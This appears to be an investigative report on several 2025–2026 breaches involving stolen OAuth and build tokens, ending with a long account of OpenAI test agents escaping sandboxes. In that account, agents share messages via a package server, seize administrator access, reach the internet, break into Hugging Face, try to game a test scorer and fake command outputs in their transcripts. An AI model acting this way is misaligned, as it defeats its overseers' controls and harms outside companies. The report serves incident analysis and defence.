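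In a press statement that SC Media and others printed, Amazon said it had "quickly mitigated an attempt to exploit a known issue" in two repositories and had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted". It said customers could install version 1.85 "as an added precaution". Amazon was firmer in the bulletin, where it said customers should remove every installation of 1.84.0 from use.

Quinn took "known issue" as an admission that Amazon had known about the flaw and failed to fix it in time. That reading has some support, because the security firm Halborn had reported a related exposure of CodeBuild tokens to AWS in January 2023. But nothing shows that Halborn had reported the same flaw, and Amazon may have meant only the recent report from the Chinese researchers.

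### What the intruder could reach

AWS says it revoked and replaced the credentials, but doesn't say whether anyone tested the old ones. It also changed CodeBuild to make tokens harder to copy from memory, but Wiz, which began auditing CodeBuild because of the Amazon Q incident, found in August 2025 that AWS had overlooked one of the processes that held a token. Wiz exploited a separate mistake in a list of trusted contributors to get administrator access to the repository for AWS's JavaScript toolkit, which it estimates is present in 66% of cloud environments.

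AWS corrected the lists of trusted contributors within 48 hours of Wiz's report and extended the memory protection in September. AWS (2026) later reported that it had searched its logs and found nobody else had used Wiz's method. That search doesn't establish what the July intruder did, because that intruder got in another way.

AWS says that in the July incident the intruder extracted an access token for two repositories, one containing the Amazon Q extension and the other for its .NET toolkit. Bargury believes the weakness affected more repositories. He asked AWS when the theft happened, what the token permitted, which repositories had been vulnerable and for how long, and how AWS had found the intrusion. AWS's bulletins answer these questions only in part. They also don't describe an audit like Cline's, which covered every release during the period of exposure. Such an audit would show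 whether the intruder had changed anything else.

Bargury also asked what AWS had got GitHub to delete. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be removing pull requests and other traces of the attacker from public view. The deletions removed evidence that outsiders could have used to check AWS's version of events, though a company may have good reason to take down abusive posts and malicious code. Zenity Labs could reconstruct much of its timeline only because an independent archive had recorded the activity.

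On the public evidence, AWS ended the access and withdrew the faulty version, but the incident is not fully contained because AWS has not shown how far the stolen token reached or that the old credentials no longer work. The incident is partly explained. The entry route, cause and most dates are public, but details of the theft and the token's full permissions are not.

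## Salesloft Drift and Context.ai: stolen access held by AI services

The token that an intruder copied from Amazon's build machine gave access to two code repositories. A month later, in August 2025, someone was using tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, to get into the customer records of a series of companies. In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel traced a breach of its systems to a similar theft from Context.ai, an AI service that a Vercel employee had signed up for.

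### What an OAuth token permits

Companies put Drift's chat agent on their websites to answer visitors. A visitor who asks about prices may become a customer, so the company will want the conversation saved in Salesforce, a cloud service that stores customer records and support requests. To allow this, an administrator logs in to Salesforce once and approves the connection, which gives Drift an OAuth token.

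The token gives access to whatever the administrator approved, which could be a single list of contacts or nearly everything in the company's account. This is safer than handing over a password, because the company can limit Drift's access and cancel it without changing anyone's login. But unless the company has added further restrictions, anyone with a copy of the token can use it just as Drift does. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says such tokens bypass multi-factor login (a code sent to a phone, for instance) and last longer than an ordinary session. The administrator proved who they were when they clicked "allow" and doesn't have to do so again. Many services also receive a refresh token, which they exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The Drift intruder stole both kinds, according to The Hacker News (2025).

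Drift has to store the tokens where its software can reach them, because the agent also answers visitors at night, when no administrator is there to log in. Each connected customer adds at least one token, and connecting Drift to email adds another.

Tokens can also stay valid after a customer leaves. The security company SpyCloud was no longer a Salesloft customer when the thefts happened but was still a victim. Trend Micro, another security company, infers that nobody had properly deactivated SpyCloud's token when the contract ended.

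### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts its security notices, the intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. In the same months they explored the Salesloft and Drift applications. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems.

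The intruder most likely got from GitHub to the cloud environment by using a key found in the code or its settings, though Salesloft doesn't say how it happened. Salesloft says the intruder searched for secrets and copied environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs and often include keys. It also lists "Rotated Secrets Found in Code" among its repairs.

The intruder used the access held by the service around the chat agent. They did not manipulate the agent's model and did not need to send the agent a message.

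The thefts from customers began on about 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for credentials such as AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. The Google researchers think the main purpose was to find these credentials. Customers sometimes paste a key or a password into a support request, and the intruder could try those credentials on systems unconnected to Drift.

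Google told The Hacker News that more than 700 organizations were "potentially impacted", though reports often say that the intruder hit all of them. When Salesloft disclosed the GitHub break-in in September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The number of companies that lost data is probably between these two figures. Companies often don't want to announce such a loss, so 22 is surely too low, while the 700 may include companies where the intruder tried a token and failed.

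### Cloudflare and Okta

Two Drift customers, the network company Cloudflare and Okta, which sells login and identity systems, published accounts of the breach on 2 September 2025. The attackers stole data from Cloudflare but not from Okta.

Cloudflare (2025), which had used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company, reconstructed the intruder's actions almost to the second. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August (UTC) and listed what it contained. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare organised its support requests, counted its accounts and contacts, and looked up how much data Salesforce would let them request. They stayed away for two days, returned on 16 August to count the support requests, and on 17 August exported the text of those requests in just over three minutes. They then deleted the record of the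 export job, but Cloudflare pieced the theft together from other logs.

The intruder took subject lines, correspondence and customers' contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare searched the stolen text for credentials to its own services, found 104 working tokens or keys, and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of them. It also disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account and reconnected them with new secrets, which it now replaces weekly. As a precaution, it changed its credentials for other outside services too.

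Cloudflare could do much less about credentials that other companies had issued. If a customer had pasted the password to their own database into a support request, only the customer could change it. Cloudflare urged its customers to do so on 2 September, 16 days after the export. Salesloft had cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Salesloft and Salesforce did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August, six days after the theft.

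Okta also used Drift, and the intruder had a token for its Salesforce account. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) reports that Okta's logs showed attempts to use the token, all of which failed. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop there was a "short burst of attempts." Salesforce refused the token, though it was valid, because Okta had set up its account to accept connections only from approved network addresses and the intruder connected from a different one.

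The same rule would almost certainly have blocked the intruder's connections to Cloudflare. They came from two addresses that Salesloft lists as malicious, and Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of its own addresses. If Cloudflare had limited the connection to that set, the intruder could not have logged in from either address, and the theft as Cloudflare describes it could not have happened.

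Customers could also have set up the limit in advance. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (November 2025) points out that Drift had declared its addresses before the attack and that Salesforce lets customers restrict connections by address. The post also reports that Okta's controls protected it again that autumn, when intruders stole tokens from Gainsight, a company that sells customer-management software. This second success makes luck a less likely explanation, though both reports come from Okta.

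The comparison doesn't show that an address limit would stop a more determined thief. The intruder had been inside Drift's own cloud environment. Requests sent from there might have come from an address on Okta's approved list, and the intruder could then have gotten into Okta's Salesforce account. Nothing suggests that they tried this. With so many other tokens to use, they had little reason to spend time on the few that failed.

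It also doesn't prove that Cloudflare was careless. Cloudflare recommends such a limit to others in its report but doesn't say whether it had considered one itself. CyberScoop describes setting one up as manual and often laborious, since each supplier has to provide its addresses, and many companies skip it. Okta itself calls the effort significant and says many services don't offer the feature. Okta also sells products that protect tokens, so it has a commercial reason to make this argument. But the basic point doesn't depend on Okta's word, because Cloudflare and Salesloft published the addresses that support it.

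### Salesloft's response

Salesloft noticed the problem on 20 August, two days after the last theft in Google's report and almost five months after the intrusion began. It cancelled Drift's connections to Salesforce the same day. It then told customers that the incident had affected only those who used Drift with Salesforce.

This was wrong. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, its mail and document service for companies. Larsen and colleagues write that Google then revoked the Drift Email tokens. Those tokens therefore appear to have worked for about eight days after Salesloft's first round of revocations. In that round, Salesloft revoked tokens for the connection where it saw the thefts, without yet knowing what else the intruder had taken. Cline's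 mistake with its npm token differed in detail, but both companies told their users that the danger was over, or did not concern them, while a stolen credential still worked.

Salesloft then took Drift offline altogether on 5 September. It also replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which Salesloft said invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key (a fixed key that the customer creates in that service) had to revoke the key themselves, because Salesloft could not. The number who did so is not public. Drift came back on 16 September, at first without some of its connections to other services.

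Salesloft had hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. On 6 September Salesloft announced that Mandiant's findings "support the incident has been contained". Mandiant finished its work on 30 September. According to Salesloft's closing summary, Mandiant verified the repairs, found no continuing compromise of Drift and confirmed that Drift was technically separate from the main Salesloft application. The summary also said Mandiant had found signs of limited reconnaissance in the main application, but nothing beyond that.

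This is better evidence than a company's unsupported assurance, since an experienced outside firm examined the systems. But the public has only Salesloft's summary of what Mandiant found, and the summary leaves unclear when the intrusion ended. Salesloft says it lasted from 22 March to 5 September, which is more than two weeks after the company cancelled the Salesforce tokens. In late August, Salesloft had told customers that it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity. It doesn't say whether the intruder was still active until 5 September or whether it chose that date simply because Drift went offline that day. If the intruder was still active, the August assurance was premature.

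The larger gap is in how the attack began. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account. Salesloft partly explains this in its closing summary. The intruder used personal access tokens, which are credentials that GitHub users create so that programs can act for them. Salesloft has since stopped allowing access with such tokens, but it still doesn't say in its notices how the intruder obtained them. They could have come from an infected laptop, a careless upload or an earlier breach at another company. Other companies would need to know which it was to judge whether they have the same weakness.

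### One employee's "Allow All"

Salesloft's customers had generally chosen Drift as companies. Vercel, by its supplier's account, had never chosen Context.ai. One of its employees had.

In June 2025, Context.ai released AI Office Suite, in which agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Context.ai says in its *Security Update* (2026) that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have allowed this. An agent that edits a few slides rarely needs that much access, but a person trying out a new tool can easily click "allow" without working out what it covers.

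Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker used the access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there got into the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and read Vercel customers' environment variables.

Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive", meaning only that the customer had not marked them as sensitive, so Vercel's systems could turn the stored values back into readable text. The variables could still contain secrets such as database passwords, and Vercel advised customers to treat all such values as potentially exposed. It also warned that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen key still gives access to the customer's database after the project is gone.

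The two companies agree on the main path of the attack, from Context.ai through the employee's Google account to Vercel. Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it believed was affected, and shut down the environment and the product. It then considered the incident over. It learned only on 19 April, after Vercel gave it information, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

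Shutting down the environment would have stopped anyone from copying more tokens, but not from using the ones they already had. Google decides whether to accept a token for a Google account, so a valid one keeps working after the company that stored it has deleted its servers. If Context.ai had revoked all its tokens in March, the attacker might have lost their access to Vercel before they could use it. This is uncertain because neither company says when the attacker first entered Vercel. In its *Security Update*, Context.ai also doesn't say when, or whether, it revoked the stolen tokens.

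Both companies also present the facts in ways that suit them. Context.ai stresses that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's own settings allowed the broad permissions. Vercel describes a small outside tool whose compromise may have affected hundreds of users in many organizations. Both descriptions can be true. Context.ai failed to protect the tokens, but if Vercel had required an administrator's approval before an employee connected an outside application, the stolen token would have given much less access or would not have existed.

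How the intruder got into Context.ai is less certain. The cybercrime intelligence firm Hudson Rock says in *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* that a Context.ai employee's computer was infected in February 2026 with Lumma, a program that steals saved passwords and other login data. Hudson Rock calls this the likely origin. The timing fits, since Context.ai found the intruder a month later, but the company does not explain in its April statement how the intruder got in.

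The extent of the breach is also hard to establish from outside, because Vercel gives no figures for the customers affected. It first identified what it called a limited subset of customers, then a small number of additional accounts after a broader search of its logs. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called the number of affected customers "quite limited", according to iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* (2026). The broader search also found some customer accounts that had been compromised separately, apparently by a route outside Vercel's systems. Rauch said that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and seemed to be spreading malware to collect keys for Vercel and other services, as TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* reports. If so, the same attacker may have compromised some of these accounts,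 although Vercel counts them separately.

Other claims about the extent of the breach are less well supported. A day before Vercel's announcement, someone on a criminal forum offered to sell what they said were Vercel's access keys, source code and database, and shared a file of 580 Vercel employee records. TechRadar's *Vercel confirms security incident involving unauthorized access to internal systems* gives the asking price as $2 million. The seller claimed to belong to the extortion group ShinyHunters, but the group seems to have distanced itself from the incident. Nobody has publicly verified what the seller had. Trend Micro also cites a Vercel customer who said on X that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, about a leaked key. If the key came from Vercel, the attacker was already using or spreading stolen credentials by then, but this rests on one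 customer's statement.

The most serious possibility was that the attacker had changed the software Vercel publishes. Vercel maintains Next.js, a website-building toolkit that developers download about six million times a week, according to iTnews. A malicious version could have affected far more people than the theft of the variables did, by spreading to users as the unauthorized Cline release had. Vercel checked its npm packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and reported on 20 April that nobody had tampered with them. This is the best-supported part of Vercel's account because npm packages are public and other researchers can examine them.

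On 16 October 2026, Vercel added a line to its bulletin saying that it had completed all its remedial work and closed the incident. It did not add the number of affected customers or the dates of the attacker's actions.

Salesloft appears to have contained the Drift breach by the end of September 2025, according to its own summary of Mandiant's findings, although some customers had to revoke their API keys themselves. The breach is largely explained, because customers can check the published dates and addresses against their own logs, but Salesloft has not said how the intruder obtained its GitHub tokens. Vercel says it has contained its incident, but Context.ai has not shown that all the tokens stolen from it no longer work. The Vercel incident is only partly explained. Both companies confirm the chain of events, but it is not publicly established how the intruder got into Context.ai, when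 the attack took place or how many customers were affected.

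## OpenAI, May to July 2026: agents under test take over internal systems

The breach at OpenAI between May and July 2026 began with agents the company was training and testing, not with an outside attacker. The agents took control of one of OpenAI's internal servers, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which stores AI models and datasets for other developers.

According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from a research model that only a few employees used and that the company never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that this model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. None of the agents were those in ChatGPT or any other public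 product. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, mostly by having AI agents read them. Almost everything they saw dates from 7 July or later, so the account of May and June depends on OpenAI's own report.

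### Separate sandboxes, one package server

Each agent working on a training or test task at OpenAI runs its commands in its own sandbox, which has a command line and the usual programming tools. OpenAI sets the sandbox's network access according to the task. Some tasks allow limited browsing through a controlled service called WebCache. The security tests in July allowed no direct connection to the internet.

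Writing software without the internet is hard because most programs depend on packages of other people's code from registries such as npm. OpenAI therefore ran its own package server using Artifactory, a JFrog product. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory downloaded it from the internet and kept a copy for later requests. Many sandboxes shared this server and logged in with the same credential.

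This connected sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The shared credential let agents store files on Artifactory as well as download packages, so one agent could leave a file there for another to read. Strengthening the individual sandboxes wouldn't prevent this, because the agents would still share Artifactory. Agents could also notice each other without exchanging files. Wijk and colleagues explain that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity, so an agent could see what others had been downloading.

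The server was also a possible way out of the sandboxes. It had outbound access so that it could download packages, while the sandboxes had none. An agent that could make Artifactory fetch something other than a package would in effect be on the internet, even though its sandbox was still cut off.

Cline's shared cache had connected two workflows in much the same way. OpenAI's arrangement was riskier because agents tasked with breaking into software also used the shared server. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls it "just bad design".

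### From a missing file to administrator access

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent got a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. It attacked Artifactory to try to make the server fetch the files. The attack failed, but in the process the agent stored a file on the server. An agent had already stored a file there on 20 April, according to OpenAI's list of events, which doesn't say what that file was for.

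On 12 May another agent was missing a protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on Artifactory that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and began to add their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The boundary between the sandboxes failed because the shared credential let agents write where others could read, so they did not need to exploit any flaw.

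Also on 13 May, an agent whose task allowed browsing through WebCache was looking for the same protein file. It found a Hugging Face user's credential exposed on the web and used it to search for the file. On 26 May, agents found six more such credentials, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a small relay program there to pass on their requests. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack, but agents were already using strangers' credentials on Hugging Face seven weeks before it, through a connection that OpenAI had given them for browsing.

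OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections from the sandboxes, but this restriction also failed on 26 May. Agents got around it by using a flaw in Artifactory to make the server send requests to outside addresses for them, relying partly on what others had posted on the message board.

OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, according to a talk it gave at the Black Hat security conference (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This was apparently the model that later led the attack. Its agents had access to Artifactory while earlier agents' messages were still there.

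On 26 June, agents became administrators of the package server. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program and prove it by retrieving a piece of secret data called a flag. They found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials and used it to exchange the shared credential, which gave only ordinary user access, for an administrator's. They then created administrator accounts for themselves, and by 29 June they could run their own commands on the server.

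OpenAI could not have patched this flaw, because no fix existed. JFrog confirms that the flaws OpenAI's models found were previously unknown, and has since released a fix to all its customers. The public record of the credential flaw, reproduced in stack.watch's *Non-Admin Users Exploit JFrog Artifactory Refresh Token for Sig Admin Token* (2026), appeared on 27 July. But an attacker needed a working login to exploit that flaw, and OpenAI had given one to every agent that installed packages this way.

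### The first attempt at containment

In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it.

On 27 June, the day after the agents became administrators, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network for services that would respond. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

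OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. The staff may have assumed the attacks were part of the test, since the test involved attacking software. If so, they should have checked the target, because ExploitGym gives each agent a particular program to attack, and the research network was not one of those programs.

The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days. Late on 4 July, their traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an account and repositories that nobody at OpenAI had authorized, along with add-ons that could run commands. They took the server offline, saved its storage for later study and revoked the agents' credentials.

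By early on 6 July (UTC), OpenAI had a rebuilt server running. It stopped giving the shared credential to new research work, blocked the part of Artifactory that contained the flaw, limited the kinds of request agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

This repair of one known flaw was quick and seems to have worked. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, and an attempt to gain administrator rights failed on 9 July. But the agents were back on the internet almost immediately. The earliest transcript that Wijk and colleagues reviewed from the restarted evaluations begins at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI, an agent reached the public bug-tracking page of a software project at 00:06 on 8 July. By that afternoon, agents had also found a new way to leave each other messages, by creating folders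 on Artifactory and writing the messages in the folder names.

The responders had fixed the route by which agents became administrators, but the rebuilt Artifactory server still served many sandboxes and had outbound access, the arrangement that had made it useful to the agents. Any other flaw in the server could therefore give agents internet access again. Withdrawing the shared credential didn't help against the new message board, because the server let users create folders without logging in.

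The old message board had disappeared only because the rebuild erased the server's contents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a side effect. Nobody had decided that the agents must stop communicating, so nobody checked whether they still could.

The rebuild also did not change the agents. The research model had trained during weeks when a message board and a route to the internet were available through Artifactory. When the evaluations restarted, OpenAI itself let the model's agents back in, whereas an ordinary intruder who had lost access would have had to find a new way in. The agents got the same kind of tasks as before, with the same reasons to look for help.

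People inside the company knew enough to prevent this. The team in late May and the responders on 27 June had both seen the message board. OpenAI says the board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. This is surprising because the June alert had also gone to security responders. OpenAI doesn't say how the information was lost. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

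When the evaluations resumed, OpenAI had ended the administrator access and revoked the credentials, but it had not contained the incident. It had only partly closed the route, and the people in charge did not know how far the agents had reached. A slower restart might have given them time to find out. They could also have removed Artifactory from the sandboxes, as OpenAI did after it discovered the attack later in July.

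### 8 to 13 July

The new round of ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Most agents weren't involved, but that is little reassurance for sandbox designers, because one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

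That main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents soon divided up the work, and one with an unusually large budget of computing time gave out hundreds of assignments.

On 9 July, two agents broke out of their sandboxes and took control of the virtual machines underneath. One agent then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it, so it went through Artifactory instead. This package server offered a way around both the sandbox and the network controls, so it made no difference whether either held.

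The same day, agents broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. It hosted CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym, and anyone on the internet could reach it without logging in. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The application gave the agents a computer outside OpenAI from which they could run programs and send requests more freely.

Other agents got Artifactory to cache a CyberGym program they had altered, under the name of the trusted original. As in Cline's case, anything that later loaded the program from the cache would have run the altered version. OpenAI found no sign that this happened.

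On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server disclose its files when it processed the upload. The files included credentials for the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service. By the afternoon the agents could run commands on a server of this kind. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers.

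At Hugging Face, the agents first got into the machines that processed uploaded datasets. Anyone who signs up can upload a dataset, and these machines did not stop an uploaded file from reading local secrets or running commands. The agents then used the credentials on the machines to get into other systems, including private code repositories, cloud accounts and the company's messaging platform.

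By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some private data. On 13 July an agent proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private repositories, which caused an automated workflow to run a small test program. The proposal was later closed, and nothing from it reached Hugging Face's users.

OpenAI did not knowingly stop any of this. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. That day, a week after the clean-up, agents used another previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the rebuilt Artifactory. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face the next day.

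### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) initially explained the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive in the transcripts.

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any ExploitGym task without breaking into the program. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, with clues about how the scoring worked.

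OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have submitted their calculated flags on 9 July and received full marks, so they had no need to break into another company.

The explanation by Wijk and colleagues is better supported. OpenAI's blog post of 26 August largely agrees with it, although the technical report of the same date still describes agents looking for solutions. The difference matters for prevention because keeping answers off the internet could have protected OpenAI from agents that were looking for answers, but not from agents that already had the answers and were trying to find out how the scorer would judge them.

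Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then considered that it might still produce a solution. Another stopped over such doubts but continued when a different agent posted "GO" on the board. A few refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Judging by these figures, a model's own doubts were a weak safeguard, at least once other agents were urging it on.

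The agents' interest in the scorer also affects how far one can trust the records. Wijk and colleagues found that in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had made a command appear to return something it hadn't. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, though they could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The altered transcripts came from OpenAI, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless its graders and monitors use some other record. The discrepancy probably doesn't change the main account of events, because Hugging Face's own investigation also found traces of the same agents.

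### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of causes, one of which is that many of the tasks were impossible or nearly so. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. The figures strongly support OpenAI's claim that agents turned to the board when they were stuck.

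Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 22% of the tasks, and some of those may be solvable. In some of the supposedly solved tasks, a model may have got the flag in another way, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

Training had also rewarded unintended methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that led to rewarded successes more likely. If the model succeeds by cheating and nobody notices, it learns to cheat. In one case OpenAI found, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to set the time of a post on a test website that had no function for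 this. It took control of the machine and changed the time directly.

Such probing became more frequent over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model. It was particularly common when the tools an agent was supposed to use were missing or broken, as in the spreadsheet task of 8 May. OpenAI admits that in training on this scale it can't ensure every task is solvable in the intended way.

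OpenAI had also deliberately trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, because customers want an agent that can finish a long job and share parts of it with other agents. In the July tests, agents that could reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of leaving notes for each other came from training with an official collaboration tool and carried over to tasks where the tool was switched off.

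The last cause is the missing safeguards. OpenAI's products use filters that block dangerous security work, standing instructions that tell an agent to stay within its task, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI left these out of the tests. It had a good reason to leave out the filters, because a test can't measure what a model is able to do if the model refuses to take it. But OpenAI also has monitors that read agents' reasoning and alert staff, and these were not running on the ExploitGym evaluations either. Monitors that only raise alerts wouldn't have affected the agents' scores, so the purpose of the test doesn't explain why they were off.

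OpenAI estimates that its product settings can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both claims come from its own experiments after the event, and it had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the monitors might do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour. Staff also have to act on an alert. When they received one on 27 June, they identified the evaluation responsible and let it continue.

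OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That may have been a fair description in May, but by July all three had been occurring together on the same server for two months, and some employees had seen the results. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was foreseeable because the company ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. No court has yet tested this allegation, but OpenAI's own timeline lends it some support.

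Horatau goes further and argues that the incident is a failure of security operations, not a story about AI. He points out that designers of web browsers and other modern sandboxes assume someone will eventually break out, so they limit the damage in advance. He is right that OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face without understanding why its agents behaved as they did, for example by giving them a package server with no internet connection. But the clean-up in early July failed partly because the responders treated the problem only as a security fault, repairing a server and then restarting the agents that had broken into it.

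## OpenAI's response: detection, disclosure and later incidents

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI didn't know either. Its ExploitGym evaluations were still running, and the company took another four days to connect them with the attack.

### Who noticed what, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts its security alerts. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let an uploaded dataset run commands, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the response on the weekend of 11 July was too slow.

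In the same notice, Hugging Face described the attacker as a swarm of AI agents working from short-lived sandboxes, apparently with a tool made for security research. At the time, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on security tasks in sandboxes. But OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

An alert about a new attack, this time on OpenAI itself, finally led the company to its own agents. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package server's credentials. Agents running on a different internal model had found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in the server's cache. The key still worked, so they could issue themselves administrator credentials at will. Agents then took over a cluster (a group of servers managed together) and read 956 stored secrets, including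 credentials for the monitoring tool.

Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert, but the agents had already read the secrets at about 14:43. OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule for its most serious alerts, under which responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the activity surfacing. On that schedule, responders would have stopped the agents by about 13:00, well before the agents read the secrets.

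On 20 July, OpenAI's responders searched an account on another company's service where the agents had been storing files, and found Hugging Face credentials. They asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it had already replaced two in response to a break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, which left little doubt that the two incidents were connected.

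OpenAI announced its involvement the next day and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network. But OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face when it talked to Hugging Face, which had noticed the intruders about a week earlier.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

In late July, Hugging Face published a much longer technical timeline, which Elastic, a security software company, dates to 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's description of the evidence. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

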